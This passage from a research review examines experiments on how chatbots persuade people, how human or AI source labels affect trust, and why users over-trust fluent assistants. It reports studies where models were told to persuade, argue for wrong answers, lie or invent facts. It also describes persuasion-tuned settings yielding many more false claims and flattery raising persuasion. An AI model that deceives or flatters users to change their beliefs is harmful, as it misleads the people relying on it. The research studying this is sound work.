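This is weak evidence about identity, because the instructions barred GPT-4 from revealing its intended party, and readers identified that party only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues had excluded open party cues because earlier research had found them persuasive, and they say a real influence operation might do better by using them. Their experiment therefore tested whether a partisan style helps when the party is not disclosed.

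### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a much larger study with the same lead author, examined what makes chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared each group's views with those of people who had no such conversation.

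The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, while a prompt to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6, or 27% more. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Giving the model information about the participant added less than one point, whichever method the researchers used.

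Across the eight strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. The researchers randomized the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that produces more claims may also change a model's tone or how directly it answers.

The number of claims may itself act as a peripheral cue, but the conspiracy experiments suggest that persuasion doesn't depend on quantity alone. When GPT-4 gave shorter answers, it made about 8.5 fewer claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim should have reduced the persuasive effect by about 2.5 points. Instead, belief in the conspiracies fell slightly more than in the standard version, and the 95% credible interval excluded a reduction in effect as large as predicted. A few claims that address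 someone's actual reasons may persuade as much as many that don't, although the two projects studied different kinds of belief.

The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In another test, the researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. On open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

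Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate share of claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The most persuasive chatbot would therefore make about seven times as many false claims per conversation. None of this required a celebrity's face or a doctor's title. AI can be more persuasive than it is reliable without them because listeners can't check 22 claims in nine minutes, or one every 25 seconds.

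The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. A model that makes more factual claims may run out of true ones. The study also doesn't establish that people believed the false claims as readily as the true ones. The most persuasive settings also produced more true claims, which alone could have persuaded a listener who ignored the rest. Still, if a company removed the human face from its chatbot but kept training it to persuade, the chatbot could become more misleading than before.

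### Where the speaker still counts

Most of these experiments took place under conditions where the elaboration likelihood model predicts weak source effects. The researchers paid people to take part, and the messages were full of evidence. Gallegos and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check and had readers tick a box to confirm they had read the message carefully.

Their human label was also a very weak source cue. Readers chose a number from one to ten and then saw a message from, for example, "policy expert #7". A voice that someone has known for years might have a much stronger effect, and it is heard throughout a conversation, whereas a reader can forget a label by the second sentence.

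Defenders of the view can reply that some of the conditions made the label more likely to have an effect. Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people had firm opinions, and Kumkale and colleagues found that a source's credibility matters most to people without a prior opinion. Many real chatbot users are attentive as well. Defenders can also point out that cues sometimes change ratings without changing how much people are persuaded. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this pattern among 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. The higher trust ratings for celebrity twins might likewise have had little effect on what people believed.

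A newer experiment is harder to explain away. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue with people about COVID-19 conspiracy theories they believed. Some of the 554 participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The model's instructions were the same, yet the supposed human reduced belief by 13.8 points relative to a control group and the acknowledged AI by only 7.9, a gap of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2).

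Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to do better. The human label's advantage probably came from trustworthiness more than expertise, since none of the invented humans was a medical expert and participants rated the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. Those who remained may have been easier to persuade, so part of the gap may be an artefact of the exclusions.

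Boissin and colleagues found no effect with a similar design. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study, especially about health. The strength of the cue may also matter. Boissin's participants read that they were talking to an "expert", while Ballot's were given a backstory and received delayed replies with occasional spelling mistakes, in a study that ran only during office hours. If that explains the difference, we can't infer much from a one-line label about the effect of a convincing human identity.

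Source effects can also work against an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced the correction's effect by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, so the warning does not seem to have worked by reducing their attention.

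The same numbers partly support the defenders. Nearly three-quarters of the correction remained after an explicit attack on the speaker, and in Ballot's experiment the acknowledged AI still changed minds. The arguments evidently account for much of the persuasion, but the claim that the speaker adds almost nothing looks too strong.

The speaker should matter more when the audience has less to reason about. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in what they implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one and 0.25 in the other. An image is evidence only if it was produced in the right way, so learning that an AI made it removes most of its value as evidence, whereas a logical argument is equally good whoever makes it. Many of the factual claims in a chatbot's answer fall between these cases, because a reader can see that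 a statistic would support the conclusion but has to trust that the statistic is real.

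## The case that AI is over-trusted without any human name

A reader who can't check a chatbot's statistic may believe it even if the chatbot has no medical title or famous face. Some researchers think people give AI systems too much credit because the systems reply quickly, fluently and confidently, and because people expect machines to be impartial. If so, a ban on cloned faces and invented licences would leave most of the problem in place, because people would still believe mistakes made by assistants openly labelled as chatbots.

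This claim differs from the view that arguments are what persuade people, although both imply that a borrowed identity adds little. If arguments matter most, an AI that states an answer without reasons should change few minds, and a person who gives the same reasons as an AI should be as persuasive. If people over-trust AI itself, an answer without reasons should often persuade them, and labeling a message as AI-generated should make it more believable. Gallegos and colleagues found no sign that the label has this effect, but they tested messages about policy, where people may see less need for an AI's knowledge than in physics or medicine.

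### Where the trust might come from

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, compare chatbots with automated systems in factories. Operators learn when to rely on a machine through training and by watching it perform. Chatbot users seldom have that training, so they judge the system by how the conversation goes. They take smooth, relevant sentences for intelligence, respond to a sympathetic tone as if it came from a person, and come to expect good answers from a system that replies promptly and consistently. Gulati and Oliver offer this as a theory, without new data.

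Other researchers have gathered some evidence on fluency. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper about language models in museums, cites a study in which readers tended to prefer a language model's medical answers to doctors' answers, even when the readers were medical experts. The readers did not know who had written each answer, so their preference must have come from the text. This preference is evidence of over-trust only if the model's answers were worse, and they may have been better.

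The belief that machines are objective could lead people to trust an AI's answer before they have read it. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output despite conflicting information. *If These Walls Could Talk* cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which just knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. In some settings, though, people trust computers less than they should.

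Users also draw on their own experience with chatbots. Someone who has had months of good help with recipes and emails has evidence that the chatbot is useful, but hardly any about its knowledge of drug interactions. *The Decision to Verify* found a correlation of 0.33 between how often people used chatbots and how much they trusted them. This could mean that experience builds trust, or that people who already trust chatbots use them more.

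Gulati and Oliver even suggest that adding a face could reduce trust. They argue that a plain text window feels private, so people worry less about being judged and accept guidance more readily. The experiments on celebrity twins suggest the opposite, at least for a famous face in customer service.

### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people adjust their trust to an adviser's accuracy. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and students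 in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

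In the first experiment, 123 psychology undergraduates saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched to the helpful adviser's answer, 80% to the mixed adviser's and 61% to the unhelpful adviser's. The researchers had picked a question each student felt unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students had therefore learned something from the feedback, but most of those who had just seen the adviser get four questions wrong still followed it on the fifth. These students rated their willingness to follow such an adviser in real life at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale, so a survey of trust alone would not have shown how much they relied on it.

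The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback. The switching rates were 90% for the helpful adviser, 88% for the mixed one and 89% for the unhelpful one, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference to how often students switched. Yet the students estimated that the helpful adviser made fewer errors than the other two. They had also resisted false claims more than true ones in the earlier conversations, where they felt surer of their own answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that a person may be confident enough to keep her own answer without being confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

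### Giving up a right answer

People who feel unsure have little to lose by switching, so the third experiment made persuasion harder. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and on that question the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to a helpful or an unhelpful adviser, with or without feedback. Instead of a conversation, about half the students got a static hint, a single line that named an answer and gave no reasons.

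| Adviser's first four answers | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| All right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| All right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

The gap between 67% and 21% shows that people can learn which adviser to trust if someone tells them the right answers. But every figure in the table is the share of people who gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of, so the students who had learned to trust the helpful adviser were the ones it misled most often.

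Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of students and the consistently right one 38%. That difference was not statistically significant and could easily be chance, since each of the eight groups had only 39 to 61 students.

The first experiment has an even starker example of a good record misleading people. After four correct answers, the helpful adviser won 96% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer. But there were only 24 of these conversations, and the students had already been unsure of their answers.

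The earlier Bayesian example shows why it is sensible to trust an adviser with a good record. In that example, 60% of advisers were reliable, and reliable advisers answered wrongly 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. A reliable adviser was therefore 1.5 times as likely to give a right answer (90% against 60%), so four right answers in a row multiply the odds that an adviser is reliable by about five. This raises the probability that the adviser is reliable from 60% to 88%, and the chance that its next answer is right from 78% to about 87%. Even a listener who reasons perfectly will be wrong about one time in seven if she always accepts the fifth answer.

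The calculation also assumes that the fifth answer is produced the same way as the first four. In the experiments it was not, because the researchers assigned the adviser a false position regardless of its record. Something similar can happen without deception when a user moves from questions a chatbot handles well to ones it handles badly, because the chatbot's record, though true, covers only the first kind.

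### People against the machine

The fourth experiment tested whether human advisers would do as well. The researchers recruited American adults online and kept 386 of them. Some played the adviser, and the rest made the decisions. The decision-makers talked to either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, they ended up siding with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, before either adviser had a record, they ended up siding with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time.

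Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes. In the last conversation, the AI won 90% of the time after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. Human advisers won 51% and 45% of the time, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

But the human advisers were amateurs, which makes them much easier to outdo than professional persuaders. They had to defend an answer the researchers assigned, which in 48% of conversations was the opposite of their own. Their typical message had 56 characters, compared with the AI's 237, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with the AI's 59%. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. One told their partner that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". A listener who trusted the AI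 more than this adviser may simply have noticed that the AI was better at physics.

### Trust in AI or the force of conversation

People can't over-trust AI as such if they don't know that an AI is speaking, so it matters what the participants thought they were talking to. The instructions in all four experiments mentioned only "an advisor". They also told participants that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but this warning evidently gave limited protection. In the first three experiments, the exit survey did not ask whether the advisor had seemed human. Many students probably guessed that it was an AI, but their results are mainly evidence of how persuasive a fluent conversation can be.

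Participants in the fourth experiment did say whether they thought their adviser was an AI. Of those who had talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly said it was. Of those who had talked to a person, 53% also thought it was an AI, which allows an unplanned test of whether people give AI extra credit. If they do, the human advisers mistaken for AI should have been more persuasive than the other human advisers. There was no detectable difference, with success rates of 51% in one group and 47% in the other. But each group had only about 60 people, so the test could have missed a difference of 15 points.

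Only the third experiment explicitly labeled its hints as coming from an AI. The instructions described each one as "a hint from an experimental AI assistant", and it appeared under the words "The LLM Assistant says". Without feedback, the hints led 16% to 19% of students to drop a correct answer they were confident about, whereas the researchers expected about 3% to switch by chance. This is the best evidence in the four experiments that some people defer to an AI that gives no reasons. But no group received the same hints from a named person, and students may have assumed that any hint in an experiment was there to help them.

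Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. The two conditions differed in their labels, in whether the AI gave reasons, and in whether it could reply to objections, so any of these could have contributed to the gap. The reasons probably account for much of it, since a single written message had most of the effect of a full conversation in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

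Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. The AI was more likely to win a disagreement when it flattered the participant's reasoning, even when the researchers counted only its opening message. It was less likely to win when it appealed to experts or institutions, although that pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for other tactics. Nobody assigned the tactics at random, so the AI may have cited authorities mostly when the participant was already resisting. Flattery also can't fully explain the AI's persuasiveness, because GPT-5 used it far less than GPT-4.5, the model in the earlier experiments, and was still highly persuasive.

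The conversations also give a rough measure of how well people told good advice from bad. The researchers pooled disagreements in which the adviser's record gave no clue to whether the answer it was defending was true. People switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 10 percentage points. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the gap was about 17 points for people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point for people who were 50% confident. People often consult chatbots because they are unsure, and the unsure participants could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

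### Whether so much deference is a mistake

The experiments set the advisers' accuracy artificially. The models could answer the questions correctly unless told not to, whereas the participants' answers were little better than guesses. Even when participants were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. Someone who always deferred to an ordinary chatbot on these questions would probably have scored higher than someone who always trusted her own judgment.

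High initial trust may therefore be reasonable. The experiments show that people have little protection when a normally competent system is wrong or has instructions to mislead them, but not that people overestimate how accurate chatbots usually are. Participants were bad at telling mistakes from deliberate deception. In the first experiment, those who had the unhelpful adviser thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers.

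Other features of the design may have made people easier to persuade than in ordinary life. Participants weren't paid for accuracy, the researchers measured belief immediately after each conversation, and few people feel strongly about topics such as canoes. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The fourth used older adults and a newer model, but everyone in it received feedback, so the most worrying result comes only from students. Five conversations in one sitting may also be a poor guide to what people learn about a chatbot over several months.

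### When people know it is a chatbot

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 adults in the UK to read about a fictional city planning an automatic flood barrier. A group of human experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant they knew was an AI, which was based on GPT-5.4 and instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

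The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, in one of four styles. The plain version answered in a neutral tone. The contextualized version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis, and the last version was both warm and contextualized.

| Assistant's style | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
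|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Contextualized | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm and contextualized | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most, although its lead over the combined version was not statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have alerted people to an attempt to influence them, which psychologists call persuasion knowledge, but they did not test this explanation. Emojis are also a weaker human cue than a chatbot that speaks as a fellow patient. Still, the assistant was persuasive without a human touch.

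The style made no detectable difference to decisions. Overall, 57% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The scenario had no correct answer, so these figures measure influence and cannot show overreliance.

It is also unclear how much of that influence came from trust in AI. The experts made their case once, before the assistant argued against it, and no group heard the experts reply or heard the same counterarguments from a person. Participants' ratings of the assistant do fit the idea that people see machines as impartial. They gave it 4.9 out of 7 for being honest and providing unbiased information, although its instructions had it argue only one side. Those who rated it higher were more likely to reject the budget, but they rated it after deciding, so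 some may have been justifying their choice.

None of these experiments gave an AI a borrowed identity. They show that an AI can be very persuasive without one, but they don't rule out that a doctor's title would make it more so. Ballot and colleagues found an advantage for a supposed human, so a ban on false identities could prevent some harm even if chatbots without them cause more.

People who know they are using a chatbot can also check its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on about half of them, and they had a web-search button beside the chat. Of these participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but those who trusted chatbots more checked less.

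A warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. It raised the odds of agreeing with a right one by nearly as much, although that increase fell just short of statistical significance, so warmth may have made people more agreeable without making them less discerning. Similarly, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in chatbots went with twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer and 1.7 times the odds of accepting a right one. People who trusted chatbots more scored no better or worse overall because the chatbot was right only half the time. If it had been right nine times out of ten, the same trust would probably have raised their scores.

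## Whether an expert title changes beliefs or only ratings

If people believe an AI too readily because it borrows a human identity, they should believe the same answer more when it is attributed to a human expert than when it is attributed to an AI. Neither the view that arguments persuade people nor the view that people over-trust AI itself predicts this advantage for the human label.

Researchers have run many versions of this comparison, mostly by asking people to rate the answer or its author. Some researchers asked whether people would follow the advice, and only a few measured people's own beliefs before and after. Expert titles usually improve the ratings, but their effect on beliefs is much less consistent.

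### Ratings of the same words

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed participants four short exchanges in which a patient asked about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a doctor had checked and expanded them. The researchers attributed the answers to a doctor, to an AI, or to the two working together. In the first of two experiments, 1,050 people rated answers attributed to a doctor as more reliable than those attributed to an AI by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and more empathetic by 0.27. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Participants found the answers equally easy to understand under every label.

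Answers credited to an AI and a doctor together did no better than answers credited to an AI alone, although the joint label was the accurate one and a hospital might expect it to reassure patients.

A professional title also failed to make an AI's advice seem more credible in an American experiment. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) attributed advice to a human nurse, to ChatGPT, or to an "AI nurse" described as custom-trained on medical data. The 1,502 participants read scenarios that included someone trying to lower their cholesterol and someone with chest discomfort. They rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. The difference between the two AI systems was not significant. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people's familiarity with ChatGPT may have made up for its lack of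 a medical title, so an unknown chatbot would have been a better comparison.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46 for credibility, while accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12. An honest AI system that gives surprising advice may therefore seem less credible than one that tells people what they expect to hear.

In Germany, 1,059 adults saw a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with answers from either a chatbot or a human scientist. Participants thought the scientist was more objective, although the researchers had expected the chatbot to benefit from a reputation for objectivity. Participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They also rated the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96), but that gap was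 smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation. These results count against the idea that people generally trust machines more because they seem impartial, at least when the alternative is a professor.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with a label that claimed no expertise. They asked 505 Americans to judge the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half contained a fallacy, such as defending a fear of snakes because it is traditional. The fallacious comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 for logical accuracy when labelled as human-written, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Participants were evidently lenient towards bad arguments labelled as human-written, even though they had just read an introduction to logical fallacies. But the experiment did not measure whether they agreed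 with the comments, and someone can overlook a flaw in an argument without accepting its conclusion.

### When the style gives the expert away

Outside these experiments, experts and chatbots also write differently, so people may prefer an expert's advice without caring about the title. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, separated the effect of writing style from that of the title. They wrote three versions of each piece of advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum, but kept the facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation the same. They showed the advice to 285 Americans with a correct label, a wrong one or none.

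Even without labels, participants preferred the expert style to the AI style on eight of ten ratings. Correct labels added little to this preference. Wrong labels had more effect on advice in the AI style. Compared with no label, an expert label raised its rated overall quality by 0.47 standard deviations and its rated fit to the person's situation by the same amount. These figures come from exploratory comparisons between small groups. Correct labels also raised ratings of fit, by 0.40, so part of that gain may have come from having any label.

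SciComm Bites describes a similar pattern for flu vaccination. In a blind test, people rated arguments by medical experts as stronger than arguments by an AI (3.59 against 3.35). A second group, who saw source labels, also gave the highest ratings to arguments credited to medical experts. A chatbot that imitates a doctor may therefore benefit from both the title and the way doctors write.

### Willingness to follow the advice

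In their second experiment, with 1,230 people in the UK, Reis and colleagues also asked how willing participants would be to follow the advice. Willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations higher when the label named only a doctor than when it named an AI or both. Participants could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The link was saved by 19.3% of those shown the doctor label, 18.5% of those shown the AI label and 22.9% of those shown the joint label, with no significant differences.

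The choice to save a link was the closest the experiment came to observing behaviour. If the doctor's label had affected that choice as strongly as it affected stated willingness, roughly 28% of people would have saved the doctor's link, and an experiment of this size would probably have detected the effect. But people may save a link to a medical chatbot out of curiosity, without trusting it.

Landrum and colleagues asked whether the patient in each story should take the advice. On a scale from 1 to 4, the human nurse's advice scored 3.36, ChatGPT's 3.22 and the AI nurse's 3.20. The human nurse's lead was about 5% of the scale's range, smaller than the 8% to 10% lead in credibility. In the finance experiment, the wrong labels improved ratings of quality and fit but did not significantly increase trust or the intention to rely on the advice. These results suggest that a title's effect weakens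 as the question moves from judging advice to acting on it, although in the UK experiment the doctor's label affected willingness to follow the advice at least as much as perceived reliability.

Hospitals can also put their branding on an AI adviser. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) showed 165 people videos of an avatar that wore a Dutch hospital's nursing uniform and stood in front of its logo. The avatar answered questions about hip surgery and delirium using the hospital's brochures. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much each feature contributed to their trust.

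The uniform scored 3.43, the logo 3.52 and the use of the hospital's brochures 3.89. The text of the answers at the bottom of the screen scored highest, at 4.42. No group saw the avatar without its branding, so the scores show only what people thought had influenced them.

Boumans and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In one, 40 students trusted a health voice assistant more when it was labeled a "specialist" instead of a "generalist". In the other, with 260 people, a health chatbot's apparent expertise had no effect on whether they intended to use it. The first experiment measured trust and the second measured intention, so the results fit the idea that titles affect ratings more than intentions. But the systems differed too, and an experiment with 40 people is weak evidence either way.

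### Guessing what someone else would believe

Some experiments that seem to measure persuasion ask participants to predict it in someone else. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) had 199 people in the UK read conversations in which one character showed another a short argument. In one, Robert wondered whether to take an invented stomach drug called Celunova. Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the character who was shown the argument was to be persuaded. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments.

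| Supposed source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| AI trained on data from the field | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |

An average citizen outscored the plain AI by 12 to 15 points, though in politics the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Replacing the citizen with an expert added another 6 or 7 points, and none of these increases was significant. With about 50 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Still, most of the human expert's lead over AI seems to have come from being labeled human.

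Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, used a similar method with workplace emails. Their 232 participants estimated how likely an employee was to follow a colleague's advice, before and after reading the advice. A reliable sender raised the estimates by about 21 points compared with an unreliable one, and a strong argument raised them by about 19 points compared with a weak one. The words "Edited by ChatGPT" lowered them by about 7 points. The sender's reliability had as much effect with that note as without it, so admitting some help from AI did not eliminate the sender's credibility.

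### Changes in people's own beliefs

*Artificial Influence?* reports the clearest sign that an expert title can change belief. Its 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief and discussed it with GPT-4o for up to five rounds. The researchers told some participants that their partner was ChatGPT, others that it was an expert on the topic, and the rest that it was a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Certainty fell in all three groups, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate belief.

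The supposed expert reduced certainty significantly more than the supposed fellow respondent did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), an article about the research, concludes that people still preferred to hear from human experts. However, both tests used the fellow respondent as the comparison, so the expert and ChatGPT could have had similar effects even though only the expert's differed significantly from the fellow respondent's. The evidence that an expert persuades more than an acknowledged AI is therefore weaker than the evidence that an expert persuades more than a layperson.

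It also weakens the view that people over-trust AI simply because it is AI. ChatGPT's name gave it no significant advantage over an anonymous stranger, and people who thought AI was objective and knowledgeable did not respond more strongly to the name than others.

Costello and colleagues asked people who had become less sure of a conspiracy theory what had persuaded them. Most cited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. But Hovland and Weiss's results suggest that people may not notice a title's influence. People whose belief had not fallen also complained that the AI was not trustworthy or objective. People may think of a source's reputation more readily as a reason to reject a message than to accept it.

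The table brings together the main comparisons. "SD" stands for standard deviation.

| Experiment | Comparison | Participants | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | Doctor or AI | 1,050 | Rated reliability | Doctor higher by 0.28 SD |
| German sunscreen experiment | Scientist or chatbot | 1,059 | Trust in source; credibility of information | Scientist higher by about 0.50 and 0.33 SD |
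| Landrum and colleagues | Nurse, ChatGPT or AI nurse | 1,502 | Credibility of advice (1–5) | 3.53, 3.21 and 3.13 |
| Nahar and colleagues | Human, AI or no label | 505 | Rated logic of fallacious comments (1–5) | 3.35, 2.53 and 2.40 |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Expert label or none on AI-style advice | 285 | Rated overall quality | Expert label higher by 0.47 SD |
| Reis and colleagues, second experiment | Doctor or AI | 1,230 | Willingness to follow; saving a link | Doctor higher by at least 0.31 SD; no significant difference |
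| Teigen and colleagues | Doctor or medical AI | 199 | Predicted persuasion of someone else (0–100) | Doctor higher by 19 points |
| *Artificial Influence?* | Expert or ChatGPT, each against a fellow respondent | 1,690 | Own certainty in a false belief | Larger fall with expert; no significant difference with ChatGPT |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert or expert AI | 1,601 | Own attitude (0–100) | No significant difference (1 point) |
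| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" or AI | 955 | Own belief (0–100) | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Human without medical expertise or AI | 554 | Own belief in a conspiracy theory (0–100) | Human larger by 5.9 points |

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from measuring different outcomes. Teigen and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues both used political messages of about 100 words written by an OpenAI model, and compared a human expert label with a specially trained AI label on a 100-point scale. The human expert label led by 11 points when participants predicted someone else's reaction, but by only 1 point when they reported their own attitude. People may expect an AI label to put others off more than it affects their own views. But the 11-point estimate is very imprecise, and the true lead could be as small as 2 or 3 points.

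Whether a study measured beliefs or ratings can't explain every result. The labels in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues changed neither attitudes nor ratings of accuracy, so a human name does not always affect ratings. It can sometimes change beliefs, as the supposed expert did in *Artificial Influence?* and the supposed humans did in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues.

The subject might also matter, but in the one experiment here that used the same design across several fields, the effect varied too little to explain why some experiments find a large effect and others none. The human expert's lead over a plain AI was 21 points in health, 20 in finance and 19 in politics. A human name did help in all the health experiments that compared it with an AI label, though not on every measure. This may be because people often want personal treatment in medicine. MIT Sloan's *Why our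 minds sometimes say no* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment.

An explanation based on stakes has less support. Landrum and colleagues found that the nurse's advantage did not differ significantly between the chest-pain scenario and the dietary one. However, their participants were reading about a stranger's chest pain, and a frightened patient might rely more on a title, or ignore it and call an ambulance.

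The results also do not fit the elaboration likelihood model's implication that a title should matter less in a long exchange full of arguments. An expert label made a difference in conversations of up to five rounds in *Artificial Influence?*, but not in the two-round conversations run by Boissin and colleagues or the 100-word messages used by Gallegos and colleagues. None of these experiments varied both length and title, so other differences between them could be hiding an effect of length.

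Of these explanations, the best is the outcome each experiment measured, which accounts for why the experiments on ratings mostly agree but not for why the experiments on belief disagree. Some of that disagreement may come from what the researchers compared. An expert on the topic has an obvious advantage over a random survey respondent, whereas Gallegos and colleagues compared two supposed experts.

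### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans

When a doctor's label does better than an AI label, the doctor's title may have added trust, the AI label may have removed some, or both. Telling these possibilities apart requires a version without a label, which most of the health experiments did not include.

In the fallacy experiment, the gap between the human and AI labels came almost entirely from the human label. It raised the score of fallacious comments by almost a full point compared with no label, while the AI label left the score roughly unchanged. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) also concluded that people favour human work rather than disliking AI work, based on experiments with adverts and campaign messages. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in those experiments thought better of the human experts' work once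 they knew who had made it, but still rated GPT-4's work more highly.

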